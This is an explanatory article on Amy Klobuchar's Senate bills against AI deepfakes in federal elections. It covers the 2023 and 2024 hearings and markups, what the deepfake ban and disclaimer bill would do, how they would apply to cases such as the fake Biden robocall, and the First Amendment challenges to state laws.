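# Amy Klobuchar's legislation against AI deepfakes in elections

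## Klobuchar's hearings and the path of her bills through Congress

Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, has sat in the US Senate since 2007. Since 2023 she has led the main Senate bills against using artificial intelligence to deceive voters in federal campaigns. The bills chiefly target deepfakes, which are images, audio clips or videos made or altered with AI so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (the deepfake ban) would prohibit deceptive deepfakes of candidates for federal office. The AI Transparency in Elections Act (the disclaimer bill) would require a notice on political ads substantially generated by AI. Neither had passed by December 2026, and Klobuchar is about to leave the Senate because Minnesotans elected her governor on 3 November 2026.

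Klobuchar led the Hennepin County Attorney's Office from 1999 to 2007, before joining the Senate, according to MPR News' *10 things to know about Minnesota’s next Governor Amy Klobuchar* (2026). Her influence over election law came from chairing the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration in the 2023–24 Congress. The committee had nine Democrats and eight Republicans, with jurisdiction over federal elections. Its chair calls hearings and markups, the meetings at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full Senate. After Republicans won the majority, Mitch McConnell of Kentucky became chair, and his name is on the committee's *Review of Legislative Activity During the 118th Congress* (2025). Klobuchar continued to work on deepfakes as ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, of the Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology.

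### The gap in federal law

The Federal Election Campaign Act, the 1971 law on federal campaign money and advertising, already bans one kind of impersonation. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces the act in civil cases, describes the ban's two parts in *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024). Federal candidates and their agents may not falsely claim to speak or act for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. No one may falsely claim to act for a candidate or party in order to raise money.

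Someone who works for no candidate and asks for no money can still fake a candidate's voice without breaking either part of the law. Trevor Potter, a former Republican chairman of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), described this gap in testimony to Klobuchar's committee in September 2023 and asked Congress to extend the first part from candidates to everyone. His testimony is in the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's hearing transcript, *AI and the Future of Our Elections* (2023).

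Even where existing law applied, its limits were unclear. Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon asked Potter about several examples. Potter answered that distorting an opponent's picture to make them look sinister breaks no federal election law, and that mischaracterizing an opponent's position probably doesn't either. He thought a candidate who fabricates footage of an opponent saying something they never said does violate the existing ban, but he wanted the FEC to confirm this in a rule.

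The advocacy group Public Citizen had petitioned for such a rule on 13 July 2023. The FEC, which had deadlocked on the question earlier that summer, opened the petition to comment in August and received more than 2,000 responses. It did not decide until 19 September 2024, less than seven weeks before the presidential election. According to the Federal Election Commission's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024), the commissioners declined to begin a rulemaking and instead issued an interpretive rule stating that the ban is "technology neutral", so it covers fraud by AI as well as fraud by forged signature. *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*, published by the political consultants' trade association AAPC, reports that the commissioners voted 3–1 against new rules, with two abstentions, and 5–1 for the interpretation.

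In *Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. § 30124*, Commissioners Lindenbaum and Broussard called the rule an important bipartisan step. After seeing the draft, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen had already said in *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable* that the agency was about to "punt". The wording of the rule supports Weissman's view, because it binds neither the commission nor the public and creates no new duties. It does confirm that the existing ban applies when AI is used. But the ban still covers only candidates, their agents and fraudulent fundraisers, and Congress would have to extend it to anyone else.

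### What the hearings established

Klobuchar raised the subject with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, when he testified before the Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023. She told him she had asked ChatGPT, his company's chatbot, to write a tweet about a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, that sometimes had lines. The chatbot directed voters to 1234 Elm Street, which does not exist in Bloomington, according to an opening statement her office released that September.

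The Elm Street tweet is a slightly odd example to support the bills that followed. Nobody meant to deceive anyone with it, no candidate appeared in it, and it was not an ad, so neither the deepfake ban nor the disclaimer bill would have covered it. A modest measure on guidance for election offices comes closest among her election bills.

The Rules Committee held the main hearing on her legislation on 27 September 2023. Klobuchar opened with two fakes. The first was a set of images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the former federal infectious-disease official whom many Republican primary voters disliked. Maryland Matters' *Senators warn that AI could disrupt upcoming elections* (2023) noted that Ron DeSantis, Trump's rival for the 2024 nomination, had used them in a campaign ad. The second was a video in which a fake Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Republicans should not be able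 to vote. Nearly 200,000 users saw it within a week. Klobuchar then laid out a plan to ban the worst fakes, put disclaimers on other AI-made ads and spell out the FEC's powers. She hoped to pass some of it by the end of the year.

Five witnesses testified: Potter; Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state; Maya Wiley, who heads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights; Neil Chilson, a technology researcher at Utah State University; and Ari Cohn, a free speech lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom. Before the senators began their rounds of questions, Klobuchar asked all five whether AI posed at least some risk of deceiving voters, and whether "we should work to ensure guardrails are in place". According to the transcript, they nodded in response to both questions.

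Klobuchar has relied on those nods since. In July 2024 she told the Senate that all the witnesses, from both parties, had agreed there was a threat. They had, but her second question expressly left open what the guardrails should be, and the witnesses disagreed about that.

Simon, Potter and Wiley wanted federal legislation. Simon said AI amplified old tricks, and recalled a leaflet from some twenty years earlier that told residents with last names from A to L to vote on Tuesday and everyone else on Wednesday. A deepfake could now spread the same lie in a trusted voice. He thought courts could tell fraud from ordinary editing if the law asked whether a change was material. Potter's recommendations matched Klobuchar's three parts almost exactly, and he added that candidates should be able to sue for quick relief. Wiley said disinformation had most heavily targeted Black voters and people whose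 first language is not English, and that social media companies were dismissing the staff who policed it.

Chilson answered that AI was already used in nearly every ad, to focus the camera, sort the footage, remove blemishes and translate the soundtrack. He argued that a rule based on the use of AI would therefore cover nearly everybody, and that if deception was the worry, Congress should regulate it whatever tool produced it. Cohn saw no evidence that deepfakes had changed how people vote, but he conceded more than his opening statement had suggested he would. He accepted that the government's interest is strongest against lies about where and how to vote. When Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia pressed him on realistic footage made to knowingly put false words in a candidate's mouth, Cohn agreed in principle that some of it could be regulated. He doubted that anyone could write such a law to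 survive strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a speech law, so by the end of the afternoon his disagreement with Potter was largely about drafting.

The Republicans on the panel were more wary than some of their colleagues who were not on it. Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the ranking member, warned against rushed rules that would burden speech and innovation. Bill Hagerty of Tennessee asked whether a campaign that used AI software to make President Biden look younger in photographs might break a law against inauthentic images. Chilson said it might. Klobuchar replied that her bill targeted materially deceptive ads and did not cover cosmetic changes.

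One objection did change Klobuchar's approach. Cohn had argued that if every ad must carry an AI notice, viewers will start ignoring the notices and be no more suspicious of deceptive ads than of honest ones. Klobuchar told him she appreciated the point, and in closing she called the question of which ads to cover the most eye-opening part of the hearing. The disclaimer bill she introduced the following March exempts minor uses of AI such as color editing and cropping, and she credited the hearing for that exemption.

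Senator Amy Klobuchar's 2025 hearing on deepfakes had little to do with campaigns. The Judiciary subcommittee met that May, the week President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, her law with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas on sexual images shared without consent. The witnesses were the country singer Martina McBride, Mitch Glazier of the recording industry's trade association, Christen Price of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports and Suzana Carlos of YouTube. *Klobuchar Opening Remarks and Questions at Judiciary Subcommittee on AI-Generated Deepfakes*, from her office, is a rough transcript of her part. She asked Brookman what regulators needed to stop voice-cloning scams, and he said they needed staff above all. She asked Carlos what YouTube was doing about such scams, and Price why a proposed ten-year halt to state AI rules worried her. She said AI's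 effect on democracy was a matter "for a different day and in a different committee", which Republicans by then ran.

### The bills of 2023 and 2024

The first of the election bills, the REAL Political Ads Act of May 2023 (S. 1596), would have required a disclaimer on political ads containing AI-generated images. Representative Yvette Clarke of New York led the effort in the House. The Senate bill never left the Rules Committee, although Klobuchar, its sponsor, chaired the committee. She supported a narrower disclaimer bill instead.

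Klobuchar then introduced the deepfake ban, S. 2770, on 12 September 2023 with Josh Hawley of Missouri, one of the Senate's more combative conservatives. At the hearing two weeks later, she joked about how unlikely the pairing was. By then, Republicans Susan Collins of Maine and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska had also signed on, as had Democrats Chris Coons of Delaware and Michael Bennet of Colorado.

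On 6 March 2024 Klobuchar introduced the disclaimer bill, S. 3875. On the Senate floor she called it "the Klobuchar-Murkowski bill", after Lisa Murkowski of Alaska. Truthdig and Democracy Docket both named Collins as her Republican partner on the bill, but Klobuchar, as its sponsor, is the better authority. Collins was her partner on a third measure that month, the Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act (S. 3897), which would have the federal Election Assistance Commission write voluntary guidelines on AI for election offices.

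In early 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a robocall in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. A Democratic operative who worked for a rival candidate later admitted commissioning it. The committee marked up all three bills on 15 May 2024, hours after Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, and three colleagues published a plan for AI legislation. The bills were the first major AI bills to clear a committee that year, according to Axios' *election related ai bills advance out of senate rules* (2024).

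Some reports give the vote on each of the two main bills as 9–2, and others call it party-line. Both descriptions are correct, and Roll Call's *Senate Rules advances three AI election bills* uses both. All nine Democrats on the committee voted yes, and two Republicans who were present voted no. Other Republicans voted no by proxy, but the official count leaves out proxy votes, as Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections* explained. McConnell and Cruz were among those voting by proxy, according to Democracy Docket's *Senate Committee Advances Bills Ensuring AI Does Not Impact Security*. Under the committee's Rule 15, absent members may record a position, but a majority of those physically present decides whether to report a bill.

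Official sources do not give a vote tally to compare with these accounts. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2024) lists the three bills as favorably reported with substitute texts but gives no vote counts, and neither does the committee's review of the Congress. Under Rule 14, the tally of a roll call normally goes into the committee's written report on a bill, unless the committee has already announced it. The action history in LegiPlex's *Us Congress Senate Bill SB2770* shows that Klobuchar sent the deepfake ban to the floor without a written report, and LegiList shows the same for the disclaimer bill. Still, three outlets agree on 9–2, and there is no good reason to doubt it.

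The guidelines bill passed 11–0. At the markup, the committee added an amendment by Laphonza Butler of California directing the Election Assistance Commission to report on how people used AI in the 2024 elections, according to Silvan, Mellerio and Dowdall in *Senate Rules Committee considers elections and AI legislation*.

Klobuchar called all these bills bipartisan, and each had Republican co-sponsors. But no Republican on the committee in charge of election law voted for the ban or the disclaimers. At the markup, Klobuchar responded that the bills had support outside the committee, in the wider Senate and the House.

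### The floor requests of 31 July 2024

She tested that claim eleven weeks later by seeking unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote, but a single objection stops it. Schumer (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, spoke first in favor of both main bills and told senators that they were less than 100 days from the first national elections of the AI age.

Klobuchar read a list of the ban's supporters into the Congressional Record (2024). It included more than 40 national security experts and current and former officials, among them former defense secretaries Chuck Hagel, a Republican, and Leon Panetta, a Democrat. Potter, OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce also supported the ban. She said the companies wanted a federal law they could point to when they took down a fake. Derek Kilmer, a Washington Democrat, and Tony Gonzales, a Texas Republican, led a companion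 bill in the House. By her count, 18 states had already passed laws on AI in elections.

She also used a recent example to show how the two bills would apply differently. The weekend before, Elon Musk had posted a video with an imitation of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice saying things Harris never said. Klobuchar accepted that the video was parody and that the ban would not cover it. She argued that the disclaimer bill would have required it to carry a notice, so people who watched only a few seconds would know what they were hearing.

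Fischer blocked both requests, objecting that the ban was overbroad and that the disclaimer bill was a recycled version of failed legislation. Klobuchar said she still hoped to reach an agreement with Fischer in the fall, at least on disclaimers, but the Senate passed neither bill before the Congress ended.

An ordinary floor vote would also have been hard to win. Ending debate on a contested bill takes 60 votes. Democrats and their allied independents held 51 seats, and four Republicans had sponsored or cosponsored either bill. Opposition does not fully explain the failures, though, because the guidelines bill had no opponents in committee and also died. The committee's review marks all three bills as "obviated" and none as passed.

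### Reintroduction, and the end of the 2025–26 Congress

Klobuchar reintroduced the deepfake ban on 31 March 2025 as S. 1213. Its prospects had worsened because the Rules Committee, which handles bills on federal elections, was now chaired by McConnell, who had voted against the ban by proxy the year before. She reintroduced the guidelines bill on 17 July 2025 as S. 2346. Her office announced in *Klobuchar, Collins & Kelly Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide AI Guidelines* that Collins was again a sponsor, now joined by the Arizona Democrat Mark Kelly.

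Klobuchar won the November 2026 election for governor of Minnesota, defeating Lisa Demuth, the Republican speaker of the Minnesota House, CBS News reported. She will succeed Tim Walz, who decided against a third term, and is the first woman elected governor of the state. She must now resign from the Senate, and under state law the governor appoints a temporary replacement until a special election. According to MPR News, it was not clear on election night whether Walz or Klobuchar would make the appointment, because that depends on when she resigns.

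The current Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not become law by then lapses. Committee approval does not carry over, so the ban had to start again in 2025 after clearing committee in 2024. To revive it after the current Congress ends, another senator will have to introduce it under a new number and take it through committee again.

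## What the deepfake ban and the disclaimer bill would do

The latest text of the deepfake ban, the U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025), would add a single section to the Federal Election Campaign Act. Nobody could "knowingly distribute materially deceptive AI-generated audio or visual media" of a federal candidate to influence an election or solicit funds. The rest of the bill defines some of those terms, lists exemptions and gives candidates a right to sue.

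### What counts as a banned deepfake

The bill protects candidates for president, Senate and House, but does not cover candidates for governor or a state legislature. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* counts anyone who has raised more than $5,000 for a federal race as a candidate, so a sitting senator can qualify years before the next election.

The ban also covers some fakes that don't depict a candidate. It applies to deceptive media used in "Federal election activity", a term the bill limits to one kind of activity. The FEC's regulation, *Federal election activity* in the eCFR, describes that kind as a public communication that identifies a federal candidate and promotes or attacks one. An ad that attacks a senator with a fake video of her former chief of staff could therefore violate the ban. The senator could sue as the subject of the ad, but the chief of staff could not.

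The ban applies only to images, recordings and videos that appear authentic and were generated or altered by AI that uses machine learning. It doesn't cover a human impressionist's performance or a speech slowed down with ordinary software to make the speaker sound drunk. Neil Chilson objected to this distinction between AI and other methods at the 2023 hearing.

The media must also be deceptive to a reasonable person who considers its quality and the channel where it appears. It meets this requirement if that person would come away with a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" than the unaltered original would have given, or would think that someone said or did something they did not. The first test suits doctored recordings. It makes little sense for a video generated from scratch, which has no original, so such a video would have to meet the second.

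The bill puts "knowingly" directly before "distribute" and doesn't specify what the distributor has to know. Someone who forwards a clip knows they are forwarding it, so the word would protect almost nobody if it applied only to the act of sharing. A court would probably require proof that the person knew the clip was fake. Making a deepfake without distributing it would remain legal.

### Exemptions

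News organizations could show a banned deepfake if they warned their audience. Broadcasters and streaming services could show it in genuine news programs, and would only have to acknowledge that there are questions about its authenticity. Newspapers, magazines and online publications would have to go further and state clearly that the material does not accurately represent what the candidate said or did. The broadcasters' exemption would not cover paid advertising, so a station that aired a deceptive ad would have to argue that it lacked the necessary knowledge or purpose.

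Satire and parody are exempt without any warning. The bill defines neither term.

The ban has no exemption for campaigns that label their own deepfakes. A label could still help them, since a reasonable person who reads a prominent notice may not believe what the video shows. A court would decide in each case how prominent the notice must be.

### Enforcement by candidates and by the FEC

A candidate could ask a court for an injunction ordering the distributor to stop. Such cases would take precedence over others, though the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. The candidate could also sue for damages. The court could make the loser pay the winner's legal fees, so a candidate who sued over a legitimate parody might have to pay the parodist's. Plaintiffs would have to prove their case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" of most civil suits.

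The FEC could enforce the ban, although the bill does not explicitly give it a role and the official summary, the Congressional Research Service's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2025), describes only the candidate's lawsuit. The ban would become part of the Federal Election Campaign Act, and under the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* provisions anyone, including a voter who could not sue, may file a complaint with the commission about a violation of that act.

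The FEC would rarely act quickly enough to matter before an election. The person accused has 15 days to respond to the complaint, and four commissioners must then vote to investigate. If the FEC's lawyers recommend going further, the accused has another 15 days to answer their brief before the commissioners vote on probable cause, which also takes four votes. The commission must then spend at least 30 days trying to settle, or 15 if an election is less than 45 days away. It can sue for an injunction or a penalty only after that, and only if four commissioners vote to do so. The maximum penalty is $5,000 or the amount spent, whichever is greater, and it doubles for knowing and willful violations. The FEC would also have to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, which the bill requires of the plaintiff in any civil action under the ban.

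The commission has lacked the four members it needs for any of these votes since 1 May 2025, according to the FEC's *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026). *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters. The Senate was due to vote on 7 December 2026 on two Republican nominees who would join the two remaining Democrats. With four members, each enforcement step would still need unanimous agreement.

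The Justice Department might also prosecute someone who paid to spread a banned deepfake, because a knowing and willful violation of the act is a crime if it involves contributions or spending of at least $2,000 in a year. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department's criminal cases do not depend on the FEC having a quorum. Congress removed the minimum sum for the existing ban on impersonating candidates, but Klobuchar's bill doesn't remove it for deepfakes, so a fake that cost a few dollars to make and nothing to post would probably never become a criminal matter.

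### Gaps in the ban, and how its wording changed

The largest drafting problem is the word "materially". The bill defines "deceptive AI-generated audio or visual media" but prohibits *materially* deceptive media, and it does not define "materially". The word may be shorthand for the existing definition, or it may add a requirement, in which case judges would have to decide how much a falsehood must matter. Klobuchar relied on the word in her answer to Senator Hagerty about cosmetic changes, which the ban does not expressly exempt.

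There is no time limit either. The section's heading refers to distribution "prior to election", but the prohibition applies all year, every year.

Platforms would have no express duty to remove anything. The ban would give them the federal law that Klobuchar said they wanted, but it has no procedure for notifying a platform and no deadline for taking a deepfake down. A candidate could in theory sue a platform as an "entity" that distributes a deepfake, but would have to prove that it did so knowingly and, in most cases, that its purpose was to influence an election or raise money. That is hard to prove when a company is hosting someone else's post. The bill also leaves in place Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields platforms from most lawsuits over what their users publish. A candidate's better option would be to win an injunction against the person who posted the fake and show the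 platform the court order.

Klobuchar's committee revised the ban once, in May 2024. The U.S. Senate's *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2024) shows the 2023 wording, struck through, beside its replacement. The most important deletion was a clause that made every violation "defamation per se", a category in which courts presume harm to a person's reputation. Without that clause, a candidate who also sues for defamation would have to meet the ordinary rules. The committee also replaced a loose reference to "artificial intelligence or machine learning" with the longer technical definition, and changed "with the intent to" to "for the purpose of".

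The committee also made a smaller change, possibly by accident. The 2023 bill clearly required every banned fake to be intended to influence an election or raise funds. The committee reordered the sentence and dropped its commas, so the requirement can now be read as applying only to fakes of candidates and not to other fakes in campaign ads. Those ads by definition promote or attack a candidate, so the change will probably have little effect. The 2025 bill repeats the 2024 wording.

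### The disclaimer bill

Federal law already requires many political ads to identify who paid for them, but not to disclose the use of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024). The disclaimer bill would require ads to disclose it, without banning the content. The committee's version is in the U.S. Senate's *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024* (2024).

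The disclaimer bill covers ads in nearly every medium, including phone banks and the internet. An ad counts if it expressly advocates for or against a candidate, or if it asks for contributions to a candidate, a political committee or a group that pays for such ads. It also counts if it merely refers to a candidate, by name, voice or likeness, from 120 days before a primary, caucus or convention to the day of the general election.

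As introduced, the bill applied to any such communication containing AI material. The committee narrowed it, and the reported version applies only when someone "makes a disbursement" (spends money) to finance the communication.

An image, recording or video is "substantially generated" by AI if someone created or materially altered it with generative AI. AI-written text alone does not require a notice. In the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2024), Klobuchar said the bill was "not about changing a hair color". An edit is exempt if it is minor, such as a cosmetic adjustment, color editing, cropping or resizing, and does not give a reasonable person a fundamentally different understanding from the unaltered version. The law firm Mintz's *Senators Advance Three Election-Related AI Bills Out Of Committee* (2024) joins these two conditions with "or", which would make the exemption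 much wider. Under the actual text, a wholly AI-generated city skyline behind a candidate would need a notice even if it misled nobody.

The notice must be clear and conspicuous. An advertiser can be sure of complying by following formats set out in the bill:

- On an image, the notice is permanently attached, in letters at least as large as most of the ad's text or in a size that satisfies the existing rules for printed disclaimers.
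- In an audio ad, a voice states at the beginning or end, for at least four seconds, that the named payer "used artificial intelligence to generate the contents of this communication".
- A video with sound carries the written notice throughout and the spoken one as well.

The spoken disclaimer would often overstate how much of an ad was made with AI. An ad with one AI-generated picture would have to carry a statement that AI had generated "the contents".

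Only the FEC would enforce the requirement at first. It could fine violators up to $50,000 per ad, taking into account earlier violations and how widely the ad spread, through a faster procedure that it uses for late financial reports. Failing to answer a complaint on time would count as admitting the facts. The commission would have 90 days to write detailed rules in consultation with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but the duty to carry a notice would begin immediately.

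The Office of Senator Lisa Murkowski's *Murkowski, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Require Transparency in Political Ads* (2024) says the bill would require the FEC to address violations quickly. The bill would do this mainly by letting a complainant go to court after 45 days of FEC inaction instead of the usual 120. The court could then give the commission 30 days to act, and if it still did nothing, the complainant could sue the advertiser directly. This could have allowed some enforcement while the FEC had no quorum. If an ad first ran in the last six weeks of a campaign, though, the process could not have produced a ruling before people voted.

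Klobuchar's third bill, the *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would give the Election Assistance Commission 60 days to publish voluntary guidelines on the risks and benefits of using AI to run elections, cybersecurity, and how election offices should respond to AI-generated information about voting. It would not regulate speech. The bill also called for the commission to study AI in the 2024 elections by 31 July 2026, but that deadline passed without the bill becoming law.

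### Five cases

Klobuchar cited three of these cases. The results below show how the 2025 text of the ban and the reported text of the disclaimer bill would have applied if both had been law at the time.

| Case | Deepfake ban | Disclaimer bill |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Biden robocall, January 2024 | Prohibited | Notice required |
| DeSantis campaign's Trump–Fauci images, June 2023 | Probably prohibited | Probably no notice, because of the date |
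| Harris voice parody shared by Musk, July 2024 | Exempt | No notice on an unpaid post |
| Republican video of Schumer, October 2025 | Arguably prohibited | Probably no notice |
| Faked footage of ballot counting | Usually not covered | Usually not covered |

The fake Biden robocall, which Democracy Docket reported Klobuchar raised at the 2024 markup, is the easiest case. Biden was a candidate and the fake was meant to influence an election, so he could have sued under the ban. The disclaimer bill would also have required a spoken notice, since it covers phone banks and the operative behind the call had paid for it. Nobody running such a fraud would include the notice, so in practice the bill would have added a fine. It is unclear whether thousands of identical calls would count as one communication under the $50,000 cap. Separately, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February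 2024 that robocalls with AI-generated voices are illegal without the recipient's prior consent.

Ron DeSantis's campaign released its images of Trump hugging Anthony Fauci in June 2023. They looked real and showed a candidate doing something he had not done, which satisfies the belief test. The campaign's best defense would have been that the images were not *materially* deceptive, because Trump really had worked with Fauci and kept him in his post. The disclaimer bill would probably not have applied, because the 120-day period before the first contest, the Iowa caucuses of 15 January 2024, did not begin until mid-September. In June, the ad would have needed a notice only if it expressly opposed Trump's nomination or asked for money.

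The Harris video was exempt from the ban as parody. Klobuchar said the disclaimer bill would have covered it, but this is doubtful because Elon Musk shared the video on a platform he owns, and the bill applied only if someone had spent money to finance it as a political ad. The version Klobuchar introduced in March 2024 had no such condition and fits her example better, but on the day she cited the video, she was asking the Senate to pass the committee's version.

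The Schumer video is the hardest of the five. In October 2025, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) published an ad in which an AI-generated Chuck Schumer repeats "Every day gets better for us" about a government shutdown. Schumer had said those words to a news site, which printed them, but the footage and the grin were invented, according to NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025).

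Schumer was legally a candidate, since he had filed the FEC's *Statement of Candidacy* (2024) for the 2028 Senate race on 7 May 2024, and the ban has no time limit. The NRSC could argue that the ad was about the shutdown, not an election, but a party committee whose job is to elect senators would struggle to convince a court of that. The NRSC's stronger argument is that the quotation was genuine. The belief test covers false appearance and expressive conduct as well as false speech, so the invented performance probably meets it, but it is much less certain that the deception was material, because the words were real. The ad also carried a small "AI GENERATED" mark in a corner. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies manipulated media, told NPR that this was not "a particularly clear or obvious disclosure".

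The disclaimer bill would probably not have required even that mark, because the transcript contains no call to vote or request for money and the ad came out well over two years before the 2028 primary. If the bill had required a notice, a small mark with no spoken statement would not have met its guaranteed format for video.

Faked footage of ballot counting mostly falls outside both bills. Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, cite a report from Los Angeles County's registrar that AI was used in California's June 2026 primary to manipulate public footage of the count and support claims of fraud. They write that election officials now worry less about fake candidate ads than about fake evidence like this. The ban does not apply to a clip of election workers that neither shows nor names a candidate. An ad that used the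 clip to accuse a named federal candidate of stealing votes could violate the ban, and if someone paid to run it, it could also need a disclaimer during the election period. The workers in the footage could not sue under the ban in either case. The bill that comes closest to helping them is the one on voluntary guidelines for election offices.

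## Free speech objections, court rulings and evidence

Deb Fischer, the senior Republican on the Rules Committee, led the opposition to both bills at the May 2024 markup and on the Senate floor that July. She said she was also worried about deepfakes, but she thought the bills were overbroad and vague. In her view, they recycled failed legislation and took over a matter that belonged to the states.

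### Fischer's objections and Klobuchar's replies

On the Senate floor, Fischer said the ban would prohibit political ads containing AI-generated audio or visuals, including those made with common editing programs. Klobuchar replied that Democratic and Republican lawyers had drafted it narrowly, with exceptions for satire and news reporting, according to the Congressional Record. Klobuchar was right that the ban is narrow, because an edited image violates it only if the image would seriously mislead a reasonable person.

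Fischer made a better argument at the markup. According to the Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar's *Senate Committee Passes Three Bills to Safeguard Elections From AI*, she said that the ban would cover unpaid speech and that fifty years of campaign finance law offered no precedent for this. Unlike the disclaimer bill, the ban has no exception for unpaid posts, so a private citizen who spent nothing could be sued for posting a fake of a senator to influence an election two years away.

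Fischer also said that vague terms would chill speech. At the markup she singled out the definition of AI, which she said would leave speakers unsure whether they faced penalties, Truthdig reported. Klobuchar mainly replied on the floor that Josh Hawley, the bill's lead Republican, would never support anything radical or broad. This was an argument about the bill's politics and did not address its wording. The definition in the U.S. Senate text is loose. It covers "any other computational processing techniques of similar or greater complexity", and it misstates "natural language processing" as "natural learning processing".

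The loose definition of AI does little harm in the ban, because nobody can break the ban without also deceiving people. The undefined words "materially", "satire" and "parody" are more likely to chill speech. The definition of AI matters more in the disclaimer bill, because an ad can need a notice even if it misleads nobody. A campaign would have to know whether its editing software counted as generative AI.

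Fischer's third complaint was that the ban reused parts of the For the People Act, a large Democratic elections bill, and that the disclaimer bill echoed the Honest Ads Act and the DISCLOSE Act. All three had failed. Mitch McConnell similarly wrote in *McConnell Opening Remarks At Rules Committee Markup On A.I. In Political Speech* (2024) that the bills came from "a familiar playbook where the first response is to limit political speech". Klobuchar pointed to her Republican co-sponsors. She could have added that John McCain sponsored the Honest Ads Act, which she introduced in 2017, so Fischer's description of it as partisan was unfair. A provision's history in Congress also does not affect whether it is constitutional.

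Fischer's last objection was that the bills would "federalize" an issue that states should handle, Roll Call reported. In response, Klobuchar listed states that had already acted, including Florida, Mississippi, Idaho and Indiana, and said Utah's law had passed unanimously. She argued that federal candidates needed a consistent standard. Congress has regulated federal campaign advertising for decades, so in that sense the bills would not be a new intrusion. But the Federal Election Campaign Act already overrides state law on federal elections, and the ban has no clause preserving state deepfake laws. The ban might therefore displace those laws when the candidate depicted is running for Congress or president.

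The conservative states' laws support Klobuchar's disclaimer bill better than her bill to ban deepfakes. She described most of them as disclaimer laws, and the two bans she described in her speech were in Minnesota and Texas.

### What the First Amendment allows

The leading case on false speech is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a California water board member, had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, which was then a federal crime. The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, rejected any general rule that false statements lose constitutional protection. Governments can punish lies in established categories such as fraud, defamation and perjury, but Alvarez's lie fitted none of them, and other people could expose it. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Elena Kagan, reached the same result under a more lenient test,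 and observed that valid laws against lying usually require proof of a specific harm.

In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a Minnesota law against campaign lies and struck down part of it. That part made it a crime to publish campaign material about a ballot question while knowing it was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. The judges thought opponents could answer false claims themselves, and they worried that anyone could file a complaint as a campaign tactic. The decision binds federal trial courts in Minnesota and six other states.

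A deepfake ban is easier to defend than that law because a court can usually establish whether a candidate spoke the words in a recording, whereas claims about what a ballot measure would do are often predictions or arguments. A fake can also injure a candidate's reputation. But the Eighth Circuit's preference for counterspeech would be a serious obstacle.

Courts treat disclaimer requirements more leniently than bans on speech because a disclaimer adds information and does not stop anyone from speaking. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), eight of the nine justices upheld disclaimers on political ads, requiring only that they be substantially related to a sufficiently important government interest. Klobuchar relied on such rulings when she told the Senate that the disclaimer bill was "on solid Constitutional ground".

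She was too confident, because an AI notice differs from the notices in *Citizens United*, which identified who was responsible for an ad. An AI notice describes how the ad was made and may encourage viewers to distrust it. Compelled speech can also trigger strict scrutiny. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against notices that California required at pregnancy centers. The disclaimer bill covers only paid political ads, which keeps it fairly close to *Citizens United*, but no Supreme Court decision settles whether requiring AI notices is constitutional.

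### California's two laws

The main state cases began with the Harris parody that Elon Musk shared in July 2024. Its creator, Christopher Kohls, sued over new laws in California and an existing one in Minnesota.

California's AB 2839 covered deceptive digital media likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, as well as fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines likely to undermine confidence in a result. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled that the law violated the First Amendment. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and a third plaintiff had joined Kohls in challenging it.

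Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and cited the fake Biden robocall as an example. The law failed because it was not the least restrictive way to do so. It punished fakes that hurt candidates but not fakes that helped them, and it let any recipient sue without showing that anyone had relied on the fake or been injured. The state's expert said that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to crowdsourced corrections such as X's Community Notes, and Mendez found that California had not shown that such alternatives were unworkable.

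He also rejected the law's requirement that parody carry a label. The required lettering was so large that in many cases it would have filled the screen. He wrote that a mandatory label "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague, partly because the state's lawyer would not say whether it covered the Harris video.

The injunction bars California from enforcing AB 2839 against the named plaintiffs, but not against anyone else. Gardner and Cleland overstate the order when they describe the law as permanently struck down, although anyone else the state pursued under it could rely on the court's reasoning.

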